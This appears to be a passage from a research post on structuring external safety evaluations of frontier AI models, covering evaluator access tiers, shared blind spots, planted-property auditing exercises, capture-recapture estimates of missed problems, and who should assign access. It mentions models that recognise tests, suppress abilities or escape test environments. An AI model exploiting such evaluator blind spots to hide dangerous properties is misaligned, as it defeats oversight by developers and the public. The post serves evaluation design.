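| 4 deep | 5.0% | 1.2% | 7.8% |
| 2 black-box, 1 deep, 1 records | 2.7% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 3 deep, 1 records | 2.0% | 0.5% | 7.8% |

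Of 200 dangerous models, 40 would get past four black-box evaluators, and 13 would get past if a deep evaluator replaced one of the four. Replacing a second black-box evaluator with another deep one would catch about three more. Replacing it instead with the evaluator who reads training records would catch about eight more, even though that evaluator has the highest miss rate in the group.

### When the ranking changes

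The result depends on where the blind spots are, which nobody has measured. This table shows the share of dangerous properties that all four evaluators miss as the assumptions change one at a time.

| Assumption | 3 black-box, 1 deep | 2 black-box, 2 deep | 4 deep | 2 black-box, 1 deep, 1 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.5% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Deep evaluators have no shared blind spot | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.9% |
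| Their shared blind spot is 18% | 18.2% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 7.3% |
| Their 5% blind spot lies outside the black-box one | 2.0% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| The records reader also misses everything in the deep blind spot | 6.5% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

Four deep evaluators are by far the best choice if they share no blind spot. They still beat the mix that includes a records reader if their shared blind spot contains less than about 1.3% of dangerous properties.

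If the blind spot is 18%, deep access is barely worth having. This is a real possibility, because good black-box tools found most of what white-box tools did in the *AuditBench* experiments. Reading training records would still help a lot.

The example assumes that black-box evaluators also miss anything deep evaluators miss, because a deep evaluator can do everything a black-box evaluator does. In practice, a team that spends all its time on probes might neglect ordinary prompting and miss things that anyone with a chat window would notice. In that case, two evaluators of each kind do far better than four deep evaluators.

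The records reader is the least certain part of the example. Training records come from the developer, and if they leave out the same things that deep evaluators can't see, the advantage disappears. But the reader doesn't have to be very good. If it still misses 40% elsewhere, it needs to find only about 13% of the properties in the deep blind spot for its group to beat four deep evaluators. Its group would also beat them if the reader missed as much as 75% of all properties, provided its misses were independent.

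That makes cheaper alternatives worth trying if the developer won't open its training records. For instance, the fourth evaluator could review the developer's own tests, as METR did for gpt-oss. METR believes OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of its most urgent recommendations. No one knows whether such a review would find even a quarter of what the other evaluators miss.

### Deep access for everyone

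The AI Evaluator Forum proposes giving every embedded evaluator the access that a company's highly privileged employees have. This is the strongest alternative to a deliberately unequal mix, and there are good reasons to prefer it.

Giving every evaluator deep access would make each report stronger. In the example, one clean report from a black-box evaluator lowers the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 7.0%, and one from a deep evaluator lowers it to 3.5%. This matters most when evaluators divide the work by risk and nobody checks the same question twice. The four evaluators would then miss 14.5% of dangerous properties on average if they all had deep access, and 26% if only one did. Developers mostly divide the work this way, so equal access may well be the better rule for many current arrangements.

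Other evaluators could also replicate the results. Out of 200 dangerous models, a single deep evaluator would catch 27 with properties in the black-box blind spot, which no black-box evaluator could confirm. A second deep evaluator would also catch 24 of those 27.

A second deep evaluator would also keep everyone from depending on one privileged team. Suppose each deep evaluator has a 10% chance of contributing nothing, because it loses access or its staff have come to share the company's assumptions. The expected share of properties that no evaluator finds then rises from 6.5% to 7.9% with one deep evaluator, but only from 5.2% to 5.6% with two. The second deep evaluator is therefore worth more than it appears from the first table.

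When all four evaluators study the same question, however, equal access helps little unless they also use it differently. Four deep evaluators with similar methods miss 5.0%. If one of the four reads training records instead, they miss 2.0%, the lowest rate in the table. The Forum's proposal allows this, since the access is "for the purposes of their evaluations" and two organisations with the same rights could have different purposes.

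The argument for unequal access is therefore mostly about security. In the mix of two black-box evaluators, one deep evaluator and one records reader, giving the black-box evaluators deep access as well would lower the share missed from 2.7% to 2.0% but raise the yearly chance of a breach from 4.0% to 7.8%. This gap in breach risk narrows if everyone works in a shared environment on the developer's premises. Using the earlier figures of 1% for the shared system and 0.5% for each organisation's staff, the chance of a breach would be 2.0% with two organisations and 3.0% with four.

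Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest limiting the exposure further by sharing some information on site with only part of an auditing team, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. If only two people in a team of twelve knew how the model was trained, they would have to judge for the other ten whether the secret details matter.

For a developer starting now, giving deep access to two organisations with different assignments seems better than giving it to one or four. The case for extending deep access to the rest will be much stronger once secure sites have operated for a while without leaks.

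### What each measure buys and what it costs

The ratings in this table are judgements, because nobody has tried the measures side by side. The time periods are also estimates. Internals and fine-tuning have separate rows because the evidence for them differs.

| Measure | Likely information gained | Security cost | Time cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internals for some evaluators | High for models that recognise tests, otherwise modest | High, but lower on site | Long preparation for the first evaluator, less for later ones | Weak to moderate; the best results come from developers |
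| Fine-tuning for some evaluators | High for abilities that a model suppresses | Medium, because of copies without safeguards | About two weeks per ability | Moderate; mostly small models with artificial locks |
| Longer testing windows | High up to about four weeks, then falling | Low | Up to three weeks' delay, or none with early checkpoints | Weak; nobody has published dated findings |
| Distinct methods on the same question | High | Low, unless the method needs new access | A few days for common tests | Moderate; signalling software and one auditing game |
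| One fresh red team per release | Low to moderate | Low to medium | About 18 extra team-weeks of onboarding a year | Mixed, and mostly from financial auditing |
| Independent elicitation research | High where current technique is poor | Low | Almost none for the developer | Moderate; large gains on some tasks and none on others |

Assigning evaluators different methods gives the most information for its cost, so it makes sense to start there. A developer can do this with its current evaluators and the access they already have. Independent elicitation research also costs the developer little, though someone else has to fund it.

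How much an evaluator gains from one kind of access depends on the other resources it has. An evaluator with fine-tuning access but only four days probably won't finish a fine-tuning experiment, so the access is of little use without more time.

### Planting problems to see who finds them

To learn whether evaluators at different tiers really miss different things, somebody has to know the right answers. An exercise could work like this:

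1. A custodian who works for neither the developer nor the evaluators trains a different hidden property into each of 40 copies of a model, and prepares 20 harmless copies.
2. Each evaluator tests all 60 with its usual access and methods.
3. The custodian records who found each property, who missed it, and who raised a false alarm about a harmless copy.
4. The custodian compares pairs of evaluators at the same tier with pairs at different tiers.

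Suppose two evaluators each miss 12 of the 40 properties, or 30%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same property about 3.6 times. For two evaluators with the same miss rate *p*, who both miss a share *q* of the properties, the correlation between their misses is

*r* = (*q* − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

*r* is 0.76 if they miss 10 of the same properties and 0.05 if they miss only 4 of the same ones. With 40 properties, chance typically moves *r* by about 0.16 when the true value is near zero, so 0.76 would be easy to distinguish from 0.05. Distinguishing 0.2 from zero would take about 100 properties.

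This is far more than published auditing games have offered. The game in which four human teams looked for one hidden objective could show that a team failed, but not how often two teams would fail together. At a day per model, testing 60 models would take each team three months, so most of the work would have to be automated, or the custodian would have to hide several properties in each model. Neither arrangement is quite like a real evaluation. Evaluators who know they are taking part in an exercise may also try harder than usual.

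Planted properties may also not resemble natural ones. In software, evaluators can partly avoid this problem by compiling a list of real flaws. *MobileCybench* (2026) tested AI agents on finding vulnerabilities in mobile apps, using a reference list of 24 vulnerabilities, none of them inserted for the benchmark. Across all set-ups, the agents found 19 and missed the other five. Without the list, someone reading the agents' results would not have known that those five existed.

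These agents were looking for flaws in apps, and nobody has compiled a similar list for AI models. A developer could start one by keeping the model versions in which serious problems were found only after release. If it hadn't yet published the details, it could give those versions to evaluators who had never tested them.

### Counting the problems that nobody found

*Capture-recapture* is a way to estimate how many problems remain without knowing the right answers. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch some more and see how many have marks. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

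With evaluators, the problems that one team finds play the part of the marked fish. Suppose team A finds 12 problems, team B finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. A found 6 of B's 10, or 60%. If B's finds are typical, A has found about 60% of all the problems, so the total is 12/0.6, or 20. In general,

estimated total = (A's finds × B's finds) / finds in common

The teams found 16 different problems between them (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain unseen.

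If the teams have 9 finds in common, the estimated total is about 13 (12 × 10/9). They have found 13 different problems, so almost none seem to remain. But the method assumes that A's chance of finding a problem doesn't depend on whether B found it, and a shared blind spot breaks that assumption. Suppose there are 20 problems, 7 of which neither team can find. Both teams are searching among the same 13, so finds of 12 and 10 would overlap by about 9. The estimate covers only the problems that the teams are able to find, so two evaluators with the same blind spot can seem to have found almost everything when they haven't.

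An evaluator with a different method can expose the mistake. If a deep evaluator finds 14 of the 20 problems, and 8 of them are also on A's list, the estimate from this pair is 21 (12 × 14/8). The two black-box teams seemed to have found everything, but the estimate from a pair in different tiers suggests that their lists were missing 8 problems. A gap like this is good evidence that the black-box teams share a blind spot, and calculating it requires no testing beyond what is already in the reports.

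The estimate can also be too high if the two methods are good at finding different problems, because their lists will overlap very little. Small counts also make the estimate imprecise. In the example with 6 finds in common, the typical random error is about 3 problems, so the true total could easily be 17 or 23.

Evaluators also have to agree on what counts as one problem. The agents in *MobileCybench* succeeded in 77 configurations, but these involved only 19 distinct vulnerabilities. If evaluators counted every successful attack prompt as a separate problem, the overlap between their findings would look much smaller than it is. Capture-recapture needs a reasonable number of problems to count, so it suits weaknesses in safeguards better than a single question such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

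### Reporting before comparing notes

Both checks work only if the evaluators haven't shared their findings with each other. Otherwise a large overlap might just mean that they talked. Keeping them apart lets someone measure how similar their errors are, but it doesn't make those errors independent, as the 27 separately written missile programs showed.

Each team could send a dated report to someone outside all the teams before seeing any other team's. The teams would then compare findings, try to reproduce each other's results and revise their conclusions. Publishing both the first and final versions would show whether a team changed its mind because of evidence or because it was in the minority. The teams should share findings earlier only if a model escapes a test environment or attacks a real system, because everyone who might face the same danger needs to know at once.

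OpenAI's pilot shows why the order of reports needs planning. Transluce has the shorter assignment, so it could finish while Apollo Research is still working. Apollo might do better work if it read Transluce's conclusions about OpenAI's tests. But if Apollo then reached the same conclusions, outsiders would have trouble telling how much of its judgment was independent. Apollo could avoid this by recording a preliminary view before reading Transluce's conclusions.

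The published comparison should separate four possible results for each question:

- The evaluator found a problem.
- It looked, with a method that could have found the problem, and found nothing.
- It looked, but its method or access could not have revealed the problem.
- It didn't look.

Summarizing the last three as "no concerns" would omit most of what readers need. Evaluators in the pilot already have some of the necessary rights. Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, let Apollo say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something an employee told Apollo, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

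### Who should decide which evaluator gets what?

Developers now mostly decide which evaluators get which access. They know what is new about a model, and they suffer the loss if an evaluator leaks it. But if access is unequal, a developer could reward the friendliest evaluator with deep access and leave the most critical one with a chat window, and each evaluator would know this when it wrote its report. Transluce must also get approval for the staff it sends to OpenAI, although OpenAI's screening is for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

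The latest American commitments leave the choice to developers. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company can meet them with a single auditor, so they do little about shared blind spots. OpenAI says its pilot with four assessors fulfils its commitments under the same accord, and Mowshowitz considers this plausible.

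Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these three points undefined.

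A government could assign tiers and methods without caring whether a particular model sells, but it might care about other things. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently the successor to CAISI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. An agency in that position could be pressured to go easy on a favoured company, and outsiders might never see the results.

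*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, argues for another option, in which third parties use a standard methodology to run the evaluations that companies publish with new models. One organisation could run them all, or a separate specialist could handle each subject. This would address the risk that staff eager to launch a model report an incomplete set of trials instead of rerunning the failed ones. But a blind spot in the standard method would affect every company's results, so the proposal works better for the tests that all evaluators run than for everything they do.

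A joint body could use the developer's knowledge without giving the developer the final decision. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American financial auditors. It could revoke auditors' accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and want auditors to define their own measures instead of checking only those the company has chosen. Assigning tiers and methods would be an extra job beyond the accreditation and supervision they propose, but the same body would have much of the information it needed.

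Roughly, the developer would describe the model and its security limits. The body would choose the questions, decide which need two different methods, and select the deep evaluators at random from those qualified, much as the experimenters in Gujarat assigned pollution auditors. The developer could reject an evaluator for a stated security reason, and the body would publish how often that happened. The body could also keep the models with planted properties.

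Such a body would have its own conflicts of interest. Many of the contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for evaluators, and the people qualified to run the body would come from the same small field. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a METR board member who used to be a founding adviser at Transluce. A body that assigned both organisations to the same question ought to know about that connection. Bak-Coleman also criticises the AEF-1 standard because its check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The joint body's rules would need to cover all three, since someone who expects to join a developer next month, for example, has a reason to be lenient with it.

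Setting up a body with legal powers could take years. Until then, developers could at least publish which evaluator got which access, why, and which requests they refused.

### When one evaluator finds something and three don't

Suppose an evaluator with deep access reports a dangerous property and three black-box evaluators report nothing. Under a majority vote, the model would count as safe, even if black-box testing can't detect that property and the three would have reported nothing whether or not the model had it.

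The figures from the first mix show how much this matters. Suppose again that 20% of models are dangerous, that deep evaluators wrongly flag 5% of safe models, and that black-box evaluators never raise a false alarm. For a dangerous model, the chance that the deep evaluator alone finds the property is 13.6%, nearly all of it from the black-box blind spot. For a safe model, the chance of the same pattern of reports is 5%. The chance that the model is dangerous is then

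(0.2 × 0.136) / (0.2 × 0.136 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 41%

Three clean reports and one alarm should therefore roughly double the original probability that the model has a problem. Someone who treated the four evaluators' errors as independent would instead put that probability at about 10% and conclude that the model was probably fine.

If the deep evaluator's false-alarm rate is 1%, the chance that the model is dangerous is 77%. If the rate is 20%, the chance drops to 15%, which is lower than it was before anyone tested the model. So a lone finding from an unreliable method deserves much less weight. Running each method on the harmless models in the planting exercise would show how reliable it is.

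The other evaluators can often avoid this calculation by checking the finding themselves. If the deep evaluator got the model to carry out a dangerous task, someone else can repeat the run on the same version. If the repeat succeeds, the vote no longer matters. But if the ability appeared only after fine-tuning, they still need a control to check whether the fine-tuning taught it. If the evidence is a positive probe result or a suspicious pattern in training records, a second deep evaluator should examine it, and the black-box evaluators can try to elicit the behaviour now that they know what to look for. If they fail, that would lower the concern only if their method had a fair chance of succeeding.

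A finding from only one evaluator should therefore trigger an investigation and, for a severe risk, a temporary hold on the release. It should not block the release automatically, because each extra evaluator adds false alarms, and developers would soon have a strong incentive to invite fewer evaluators.

Someone also has to settle disputes that the evidence leaves open. Under Transluce's agreement, disagreements about access or redactions can go from its contact at OpenAI to executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly. Disagreements between assessors could follow the same route, as long as the committee saw the original reports and not only a summary by OpenAI's staff.

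Old clean reports need particular care when they conflict with a new finding. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and want those findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. If three evaluators found no problem in an October checkpoint and a fourth found one in the December version, the first three reports might be accurate and still give almost no reason to doubt the fourth.
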